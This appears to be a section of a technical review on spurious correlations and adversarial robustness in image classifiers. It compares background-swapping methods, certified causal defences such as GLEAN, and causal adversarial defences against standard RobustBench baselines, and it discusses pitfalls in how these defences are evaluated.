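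Two methods from 2026 automate the cutting and pasting. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) train a small detector to separate object from background. For Waterbirds, it needs only 287 images with coarse patches marked by hand. Their method, AutoBackSwap, then fills the hole left by the object in each background and pastes other objects onto it. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in per cent. For the Waterbirds column, the training set contained no bird on a mismatched background. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of dogs, and the table uses its hard version, which has two backgrounds per breed. Spurious Vehicles is a similar synthetic set.

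| Method | Waterbirds | Spawrious | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.4 | 51.3 | 9.5 |
| Group DRO | 27.6 | 47.1 | 4.8 |
| Chang and colleagues | 79.1 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 92.2 | 64.3 | 87.2 |

Group DRO fails here because it has no rare group to prioritise, while the two editing methods create the missing combinations. AutoBackSwap clearly beats Chang and colleagues' method only on Waterbirds, but it needs far less labelling, since the older method uses an outline for every training image. The quality of the filled-in background hardly matters, as using scrambled pixels instead of a realistic filling lowers performance by only about two points. Masks that are too small do much more damage, presumably because parts of the original bird remain in the background and end up next to a different bird.

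Roder and Schweighofer also show that large pretrained models still have the problem. Without further training, CLIP scored 31.5% on the worst Waterbirds group. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both text and images, scored 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background and much less without that instruction.

The second method, from *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026), uses a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around each object. Contrastive learning then gives pictures of the same object similar representations. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' terms, this treats the object as content and the background as style. The final stage of training uses group DRO.

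The new method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, against 70.8% for ordinary training. But retraining only the last layer on balanced data, a much simpler method, reached 92.3%. Without the contrastive stage, the new method scored 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO on the original photographs. The painted backgrounds therefore seem to help only when the training objective also requires the network to ignore them. The lead was clearer on MetaShift, a set of photographs grouped by context, at 81.7% against 78.3%.

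Chang and colleagues used a pixel attack for training, not as a test. They applied FGSM to the background alone and trained the network to give the right label anyway. Accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds fell from 76.1% to 69.3%, and on ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds it stayed at about 51.5%. On the camera-trap images the AUROC rose by 1.7, which is within the variation between runs. These results suggest that adversarial training does not teach a network to ignore whatever the attacker can alter. A likely reason is that an attacked meadow still looks like a meadow, so the network can learn to recognise grass despite the perturbation, and grass still predicts the label.

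### What adversarial training does to background reliance

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the whole image. Moayeri and colleagues, who used tinted CIFAR-10 images to show that a spurious feature can help against attacks, analyse the consequences in a linear model. In their model, the target depends only on the core features, and the spurious features add no information once the core features are known. Ordinary regression with enough data therefore gives the spurious features no weight, so any weight they receive under adversarial training is due to the attack.

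Let $\theta$ be the predictor's weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its error on clean data. The attacker moves each prediction further in the direction of its existing error, by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their average size is about $0.8\sigma$, and the mean squared error under attack is

$$\sigma^2 + 1.6\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\,\|\theta\|_q^2,$$

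which also gives the 2.63 and 3.60 of the two-feature example. The meaning of $\|\theta\|_q$ depends on the attacker's budget. If the budget limits the sum of all changes, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the largest weight. If it limits the total change, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the square root of the summed squared weights. Under a limit on each feature separately, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in the training data the spurious feature $S$ equals either the core feature $C$ or $3C$. The three predictors below then give identical answers on clean data. The table lists how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can change each predictor's output.

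| Predictor | Limit on summed changes | Limit on total change | Limit on each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\tfrac12 C + \tfrac12 S$, where $S = C$ | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| $\tfrac13 S$, where $S = 3C$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An equal copy is enough to protect the predictor under the first two budgets, but only the larger copy helps under a limit on each feature. Adversarial training would then move the weight to $S$, and if the correlation later reversed, so that $S = -3C$, the predictor would output $-C$. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations with two core and three spurious features. A larger attack budget increased reliance on the spurious features under the first two kinds of limit, but did so under the third only after they had scaled those features up.

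A meadow is a spurious feature with a large signal, so the theory predicts that adversarial training should preserve or increase reliance on it. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last layer of their 20 adversarially trained ResNets on Waterbirds, then comparing accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than an ordinary network's in all ten networks trained with a limit on the total change and in six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. On ImageNet-9, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were switched to ones from random classes, while a ResNet-50 trained against the largest total change lost 18.9%.

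Adversarially trained networks also retained a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, but not on ImageNet-C, where objects keep their backgrounds. This comparison is not fully convincing, because weaker networks can retain a smaller share even without adversarial training. In Mao and colleagues' figures for ordinary networks, ObjectNet accuracy is 38% of ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-152 but only 30% for the weaker ResNet-18. The experiments with swapped backgrounds are better evidence because they change only the background.

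The size of the signal may also explain why the two budgets differ. When Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or its surroundings, networks trained with a per-pixel limit relied more on the surroundings than ordinary networks did in a task with ten broad classes, but not consistently with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suggest that typical backgrounds differ less between classes when there are 1,000 of them, so a small perturbation can erase the differences. Some larger networks trained with a per-pixel limit even depended less on backgrounds than ordinary ones, which the linear theory does not explain. CausalAdv, CAFE and HICAT all train with a per-pixel limit, so the trade-off may be mild or absent for them, depending on the dataset.

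Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-9 pictures with backgrounds from either the same class or random classes, then attacked each network on test pictures with the same type of background. The networks with matching backgrounds were more accurate, and in nearly all cases their lead was larger under attack than on clean images. A network that learns to ignore backgrounds stops using a cue that small perturbations can barely change. Background swapping could therefore lower robust accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Attacking the networks from the swapping experiments would show whether it does.

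### A certificate for several domains

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, try to obtain both kinds of robustness in one network. Their method, GLEAN, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, extends randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise $\eta$ to the image many times and returns the most common answer of an underlying classifier $f$:

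$$g(x) = \arg\max_y P\big(f(x + \eta) = y\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation with a total size below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this certified radius is 0.32. Testers estimate the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of error, here at most 0.1%. Unlike a score under AutoAttack, the certificate covers every possible attack within the radius. It guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is right.

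A smoothed classifier can still rely on a spurious feature. Qiao and colleagues trained one on coloured digits and tested it on digits with the colours reversed. It was right 21.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% for digits without colour. The average certified radius, in which wrong answers count as zero, fell from 0.37 to 0.07.

GLEAN's causal graph has a domain variable that changes how the spurious factors correlate with the label, but not how the causal factors determine it. An encoder $\Psi$ is supposed to extract the causal factors, and Qiao and colleagues train it with the IRM penalty on two domains. They also build it so that it never increases distances:

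$$\|\Psi(x) - \Psi(x')\|_2 \le \|x - x'\|_2.$$

GLEAN's encoder satisfies a Lipschitz constraint with constant 1, which means that a change to the image can't cause a larger change in the representation. Each linear layer uses an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and the activation function only sorts numbers. GLEAN adds the noise to the representation instead of the image and computes the certified radius there. The same radius holds for the image, because an attacker who moves the image by 0.3 can move the representation by at most 0.3.

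The certificate for a single image needs only the Lipschitz constraint and the sampling, so it holds in any domain, whether or not the representation is causal. The guarantee across domains is much weaker. The theorem guarantees that two images from different domains receive the same answer and the same radius if their causal representations are identical, which is true of any classifier that reads only the representation. The difficult step is to give a cow on a beach the same representation as a cow in a meadow, and the theorem assumes this instead of proving it. That assumption rests on IRM, which can fail when there are many spurious features and only two training domains.

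The second theorem also defines the classifier with noise on the image, while its proof deals with noise on the representation. The testing procedure follows the proof, so this mismatch does not invalidate the certificates. GLEAN hardly needs the noise at test time, because its classifier is a single linear layer and each task has two classes. Smoothing such a classifier does not change its predictions, and the certified radius is the distance from the representation to the decision boundary, which one could calculate directly.

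For $\sigma = 0.25$, the table shows certified accuracy, the percentage of test images with a correct answer and a certified radius of at least the stated size. A radius of 0 requires only a correct answer. Consistency is a form of smoothing that also trains the network to give the same answer for different noise. The CelebA task is to detect smiles, with blond hair as the spurious feature. The DomainNet task is to tell animals from vehicles, with drawing style as the spurious feature. The correlation reverses in every test set.

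| Dataset | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.9 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Plain smoothing | 11.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 0.07 |
| | Consistency | 10.7 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| | GLEAN | 66.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Plain smoothing | 32 | 20 | 13 | 0.20 |
| | Consistency | 24 | 20 | 17 | 0.19 |
| | GLEAN | 56 | 38 | 21 | 0.38 |
| DomainNet | Plain smoothing | 32 | 24 | 11 | 0.21 |
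| | Consistency | 26 | 25 | 24 | 0.24 |
| | GLEAN | 53 | 22 | 13 | 0.27 |

GLEAN has the highest average radius of the methods compared on all three datasets, but a classifier that ignored the image and always gave the same answer would have a higher one on each. The test sets contain both classes in equal numbers, so this classifier would have a certified accuracy of 50% at every radius in the table. With 100,000 samples the largest possible radius is about 0.95, so its average radius would be about 0.48. The other methods score far below 50% because they follow the reversed feature. GLEAN's 53% on DomainNet is hard to distinguish from guessing, which would be right half the time.

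On the coloured digits, one kind of robustness does not bring the other. Colour agrees with the label in 10% of the test images, so the Consistency network's accuracy of 10.7% suggests that it follows colour almost exclusively. Yet nearly all of its correct answers remain certified at a radius of 0.9, compared with only a quarter for GLEAN, which must rely more on shape. Part of the difference comes from the Consistency method's training for stable answers, but even with plain smoothing, which lacks that training, almost half remain certified. Colour is harder for an attacker to reverse than shape, as expected, because it is the larger signal.

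GLEAN's certified radii, all below 1, are also small compared with the changes the usual attacks make. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 to every value of a 64 by 64 colour image has a total size of about 3.5.

Qiao and colleagues tested each component by removing it. Without the IRM penalty, results were worse on all three datasets. Without the Lipschitz constraint, results were slightly worse on coloured digits and CelebA but better on DomainNet, and the certificate no longer applied to the image. The IRM penalty therefore seems to provide the accuracy in new domains, while the constraint makes the answers provably stable. The smoothing methods in the comparison had no IRM penalty, so a fairer comparison would include IRM combined with ordinary smoothing. If that combination matched GLEAN, the advantage would come from IRM and the information about domains, not from the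 new certificate.

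## How causal defences compare with standard ones

Most causal defences add something to an existing method, such as a second classifier or a corrected training target. A fair test of the causal part measures how much robust accuracy changes when only that part is added. This is difficult because several ordinary choices affect robust accuracy more than a typical causal defence does.

### What has to stay the same

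The size of the network matters a good deal. RobustBench lists one training recipe from 2021 at three sizes, each trained with the same 100 million generated images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy is 58.50% for the small PreActResNet-18, 63.38% for WRN-28-10 and 66.10% for WRN-70-16. (In these names the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width, as a multiple of a standard width.)

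Training data matter at least as much. The decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss, another method on the leaderboard, scores 57.09% on WRN-34-10 without extra images and 67.73% on the slightly shallower WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images.

A method can also benefit from extra data indirectly, through a pretrained model. Luo and colleagues say they matched architecture, data and training schedule when they compared HICAT with other methods. But HICAT takes its heat maps for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from a robust ResNet-18 that others had trained and published through RobustBench. Some ResNet-18s on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard were trained on 10 million generated images and others on none, so HICAT may benefit from data that UIAT, which uses no heat maps, did not have.

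The choice of which checkpoint to report can produce an apparent gain by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, robust overfitting lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by 5.5 points between the best checkpoint and the last. Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with an old method's last one could therefore show a larger improvement than CausalAdv's.

The budget has to be the same for every method and suit the dataset. A change of 8/255 is the usual test on CIFAR-10 but an easy one on MNIST, where Zhang and colleagues allow 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times as much.

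A score near 50% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point, and retraining the same network adds further random variation. A half-point gain from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

### Defences that only looked robust

A matched comparison is still misleading if the attack fails for some reason other than the model's robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them gave the attacker useless gradients, and new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

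Rounding every pixel to black or white is a simple way to make the gradient useless to an attacker. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. The network may still be easy to fool with a change large enough to flip some of the rounded pixels. An attacker can get around the zero gradient with BPDA, the approximation that testers also use against purifiers.

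Randomness in a defence adds noise to an attacker's estimate of which direction to change each pixel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 0.1 on average, but the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the right direction 54% of the time, the average of 100 draws 84% of the time, and the average of 400 draws 98% of the time. An attack that uses one draw per step can therefore fail against a defence that would not withstand an attack that averages many draws.

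Attacks can also stop too early. Five PGD steps of 1/255 cannot use the full budget of 8/255. Even an attack that can use the full budget may stop before it converges, as when CausalAdv-M lost further accuracy at 100 steps.

Athalye and colleagues also proposed the warning signs that Zhang and colleagues looked for in CausalAdv. Such checks can expose a bad test, but passing them does not rule out a better attack.

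For that reason testers also want an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the defences' proposers had tried to test them adaptively. One was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. RobustBench lists a network with this defence at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after many restarts of one of the attacks, and cites an adaptive evaluation that reduced a similar network's accuracy to 0.16%.

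AutoAttack made it much harder to rely on weak tests. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and testing tool, AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and often found robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure. But AutoAttack is not tailored to each defence. RobustBench therefore also lists a "best known" robust accuracy on its leaderboard, which can come from a stronger attack, and invites researchers to submit such attacks.

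Four entries show why that column matters here. Like many causal defences, each adds a component to a network that was already robust. The component is either a neural ODE block, which computes features by following a differential equation, or MeanSparse, which replaces feature values close to their average with that average. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Added component | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
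|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, WRN-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, the components seemed to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under attacks that bypassed the components, all four networks scored lower with the added component than without it. Perturbations crafted on the original network and then transferred were enough to bypass the ODE block. The correction for the CIFAR-100 network appears on a separate RobustBench leaderboard. The mistaken gains under AutoAttack are about the same size as the gains that most causal defences report.

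The comparison is less worrying for CausalAdv, CAFE and HICAT, because they change only the training and produce an ordinary network. However, *Auto-ART* cites work showing that TRADES, which CausalAdv-T builds on, can mask gradients under some settings.

CiiV, CausalIB and CausalDiff all use random noise when they classify an image, and CausalDiff also runs a search. RobustBench restricts defences that do either, because standard attacks do not test them reliably. Its April 2026 list of 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 includes none of the causal defences discussed here, not even those that would qualify.

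### The causal defences side by side

The table gives the gain under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percentage points on CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise. The baseline is the closest available match without the causal component. "Attacked images" refers to the version of the defence that the gain applies to.

| Defence | Assumed graph | What the opponent controls in training | Attacked images in training | Gain over matched baseline | Adaptive test |
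|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Content and style → image; content → label | Pixels | Yes | 2.0 over adversarial training, 1.6 over TRADES | PGD on its own losses; little effect |
| CAFE | Unseen confounder → features and label; attack as instrument | Pixels, and features inside the network | Yes | 0.6 to 3.9 over five defences, on three datasets | Only training changes |
| HICAT | Object → label; background may help or mislead | Pixels | Yes | 2.4 over UIAT, 1.5 over DHAT | None; only training changes |
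| CiiV | Unseen confounder → image and prediction; mask as instrument | Nothing | No | 4.7 for its penalty (CIFAR-100) | None that averages over its randomness |
| CiiV + adversarial training | Same | Pixels | Yes | 11.0 over adversarial training | Same |
| CausalIB | Style as confounder; added noise as instrument | Nothing | No | 10.1 over the plain bottleneck (AlexNet) | Gradient checks, one of them suspicious |
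| CausalDiff | Content and style → image; content → label | Nothing | No | 4.1 for separating content from style, on 512 images | Exact gradients; averaging only with approximate ones |
| Deep CAMA | Label, manipulation and other causes → image | Nothing | No, but shifted images | No matched baseline; 3.4% accuracy | None |

GLEAN is missing because its results are certified radii rather than AutoAttack scores.

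The three defences whose training produces an ordinary network gain between 0.6 and 3.9 points. All the larger gains come from defences that use randomness at prediction time. Weak attacks may have inflated these larger figures, or noise and generative models may help more than extra training losses. Only tests with better attacks can show which explanation is right.

Tang and colleagues also ran attacks that need no gradients, with the budget doubled to 16/255. CiiV's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 85.60% and 86.75%, compared with 86.89% on clean images. This rules out the crudest failure, in which random search works better than gradient descent. But the attacks also barely reduced the accuracy of randomised smoothing, and reduced that of adversarial training by only about 6 points, so they are too weak to show how robust any of these defences is.

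### Baselines that move more than the gains

Each gain in the table is the difference in score between two networks that the same group trained. Scores for the same standard method differ between papers by more than most of these gains. The next table shows AutoAttack scores, in per cent, for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 without extra images.

| Method | RobustBench | CausalAdv paper | CAFE paper | CAFE paper, with CAFE added |
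|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.04 | 49.58 | 45.6 | 49.5 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 52.46 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| AWP | 56.17 | – | 50.1 | 51.1 |

CAFE raises adversarial training to 49.5%, which is what Zhang and colleagues got from adversarial training alone. Even with CAFE added, TRADES remains 3 points below its leaderboard score and AWP 5 points below. (The leaderboard's TRADES entry uses a budget of about 7.9/255, but the difference is too small to matter.) Kim and colleagues treated every method in their paper alike, so their comparison is still fair. But when a component improves a weakly trained baseline, a better schedule or an earlier checkpoint might have produced the same gain.

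The same problem affects claims about the state of the art. Zhang and colleagues call CausalAdv comparable to the state of the art because CausalAdv-T's 54.09% is close to the 53.74% of hypersphere embedding. RobustBench attributes that 53.74% to WRN-34-20, a wider network than CausalAdv's, so the comparison puts CausalAdv at a disadvantage. But AWP had already reached 56.17% in 2020 with the same architecture as CausalAdv and no extra data.

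Results vary even more when rival groups re-test a defence. The CausalDiff paper, for example, reports low scores for CausalAdv. Tests by a group with no method of its own to promote would be more reliable.

### The best standard defences

The strongest networks on the RobustBench leaderboard come from ordinary adversarial training at very large scale. The table gives selected CIFAR-10 entries from the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the best known robust accuracy in per cent.

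| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million generated | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| WRN-82-8 | 300 million generated | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WRN-34-20, best without extra images | None | 86.10 | 58.09 |
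| WRN-34-10, best without extra images | None | 85.32 | 58.04 |
| WRN-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |

The top entry is from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They worked out how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images.

Robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since the first entry. Of that rise, 14.0 points came on WRN-34-10 without extra images, so they must come from better training methods. Some of this gain is probably just careful tuning, since Zhang and colleagues scored 5.5 points higher than the original entry with plain adversarial training. The remaining 15.7 points came with larger networks and generated data.

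The leaderboard does not cleanly separate the effects of network size and training data. Within the 2021 recipe, moving from PreActResNet-18 to WRN-70-16 added 7.6 points. With the decoupled loss, adding 20 million generated images added 10.6 points. At the top, where both networks trained with 300 million images, the larger one leads by only 2.1 points. These effects overlap because a large network needs a lot of data to be useful, so adding them up would count part of the gain twice. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large ones from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

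Scaling may also improve robustness only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes scaling results in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too. It adds that low-quality generated images limit the benefit of more data.

For ImageNet, the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 30 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard for this setting, with an average accuracy of 46.69% under AutoAttack and 73.12% on clean images. HICAT's WRN-28-10 scored 42.85% and 67.12%, both below average. Networks on the leaderboard can be much larger, so these gaps don't show that HICAT is a weaker method. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) attributes impressive ImageNet results to big models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

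Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy robust networks lose on clean images. He compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of his pairings across all four leaderboards are only approximate, but the average loss on CIFAR-10 is similar, at 7.9 points, when only exact matches are counted.

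Causal defences also reduce accuracy on clean images. HICAT's WRN-28-10 classifies 85.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against the 96.0% that Bunzel gives for an ordinary network of that architecture. Luo and colleagues write that HICAT "breaks the conventional clean-robust trade-off", but their comparison is with rival methods, which it beats on both clean and attacked images. CausalAdv-T on WRN-34-10 also falls between 10 and 11 points short of the 94.93% that Tang and colleagues measured for an undefended network. Both gaps are larger than the leaderboard average, though many leaderboard entries used extra data.

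CausalDiff, at 83.01%, is the only causal defence that scores above the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. The two scores should not be ranked together, because CausalDiff's test set seems to have been small and RobustBench restricts classifiers like CausalDiff.

The other methods trail the leaders mostly because of scale, so comparing CausalAdv's 54% with 73.71% is a poor test of whether causality helps. If their tests are sound, these methods do improve on a matched network, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. More data and larger networks added 10 or 15 points but required vastly more computation. An extra head like CausalAdv's takes very little computation to train, and a gain of 2 points would be worth having if it persisted on a strong network. However, CAFE's gains shrink as the baseline improves, which is discouraging. Zhang, Weng and colleagues did add generated images to DHAT, but their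 results are suspiciously regular and therefore weak evidence.

### Does separating content from style go with robustness?

If causal defences work because they separate content from style, those that separate the two more completely should resist attack better. Ness and colleagues tested this in the same study that found little information in CausalAdv's style signal. They trained four causal models on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving twelve networks. CausalAdv, CaaM and DICE used ResNet-18, but Deep CAMA kept its own architecture, a variational autoencoder.

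CaaM and DICE approximate an average over confounders,

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid X, s)\, P(s),$$

which weights each style $s$ by how common it is overall, and not by how often it accompanies this kind of picture. For a cow on a meadow, the prediction would average over meadows, beaches and deserts. CaaM splits the features with an attention mask and its complement, then sorts the training images into groups with similar style. DICE blanks out the pixels that most affect a reference classifier's loss and treats what remains as the confounder. It keeps a store of 20 such remainders to average over, and it also trains on attacked images.

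To measure separation, the study used distance correlation. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, it takes the distance between their content signals and the distance between their style signals. After subtracting row and column averages, these become $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. With $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{dCov}(C,S) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{DC}(C,S) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}(C,S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(C,C)\,\mathrm{dCov}(S,S)}}.$$

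The distance correlation between the content and style signals, $\mathrm{DC}(C,S)$, is high if images with similar content signals also tend to have similar style signals, and zero only if the two signals are independent. Separation is $1 - \mathrm{DC}(C,S)$. Two more measures use the distance correlation between the image and each signal. The last two measure how well a decoder can rebuild the image from each signal, roughly as the share of the decoder's error that the signal removes.

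The seven attacks were FGSM, four versions of PGD and two of the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older method that looks for small perturbations. They did not include AutoAttack. The table gives separation and the pixel information in the style signal, both averaged over the three datasets. It also gives accuracy in per cent, with accuracy under attack averaged over the seven attacks.

| Model | Trains on attacked images | Separation | Pixel information in style | CIFAR-10: clean / attacked | CIFAR-100: clean / attacked |
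|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | No | 0.92 | 0.37 | 35.1 / 23.3 | 15.2 / 9.2 |
| CausalAdv | Yes | 0.82 | 0.01 | 80.5 / 45.4 | 52.4 / 23.7 |
| DICE | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 79.3 / 39.7 | 52.1 / 22.3 |
| CaaM | No | 0.13 | 0.46 | 83.6 / 4.5 | 54.7 / 1.7 |

Across the twelve networks, separation correlated at −0.820 with the number of points lost under attack ($p = 0.001$) and at −0.720 with the share of accuracy lost ($p = 0.008$). Ness and colleagues call this "strong evidence" that causal separation helps. Separation's correlation with accuracy under attack was only 0.429, which is not significant. Measuring robustness by the number of points lost makes weak classifiers such as deep CAMA look more robust than they are.

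More pixel information in the style signal correlated with lower accuracy under attack (−0.725, $p = 0.008$). This fits poorly with a causal interpretation, because a style signal that described the background would contain pixel information. It fits better with the fact that CausalAdv, the most robust model on all three datasets, has an almost empty style signal.

The significance levels need some correction because the study reports 20 correlations, from five measures and four outcomes, and one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Dividing the threshold by 20 gives 0.0025, and only the correlation of −0.820 passes.

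A bigger difficulty is that the twelve networks come from four designs, and networks of the same design have much in common, so they are not independent cases. Averaging each design over the three datasets leaves four data points, with a correlation of −0.89 and a $p$-value of about 0.11. The result also depends heavily on CaaM, which has the lowest separation and by far the largest losses. Without CaaM's three networks, the correlation between separation and points lost weakens to −0.48, with a $p$-value of about 0.19.

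CaaM, which does not train on attacked images, was meant to recognise objects in unusual surroundings, and nobody had designed it to withstand PGD.

Comparing CausalAdv with DICE avoids that problem. Both use ResNet-18 and train on images attacked with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, separation is 0.90 for CausalAdv and 0.20 for DICE, yet their accuracy under attack differs by only 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the difference in separation is smaller, 0.85 against 0.33, but the difference in accuracy is larger, at 5.7 points. On MNIST, DICE separates the signals slightly better and CausalAdv is slightly more robust, though an attack budget of 8/255 has little effect on either method there.

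Ness and colleagues also tracked DICE during training on CIFAR-100. After a certain point, its separation kept rising while its accuracy under PGD fell, which they suggest may indicate overfitting.
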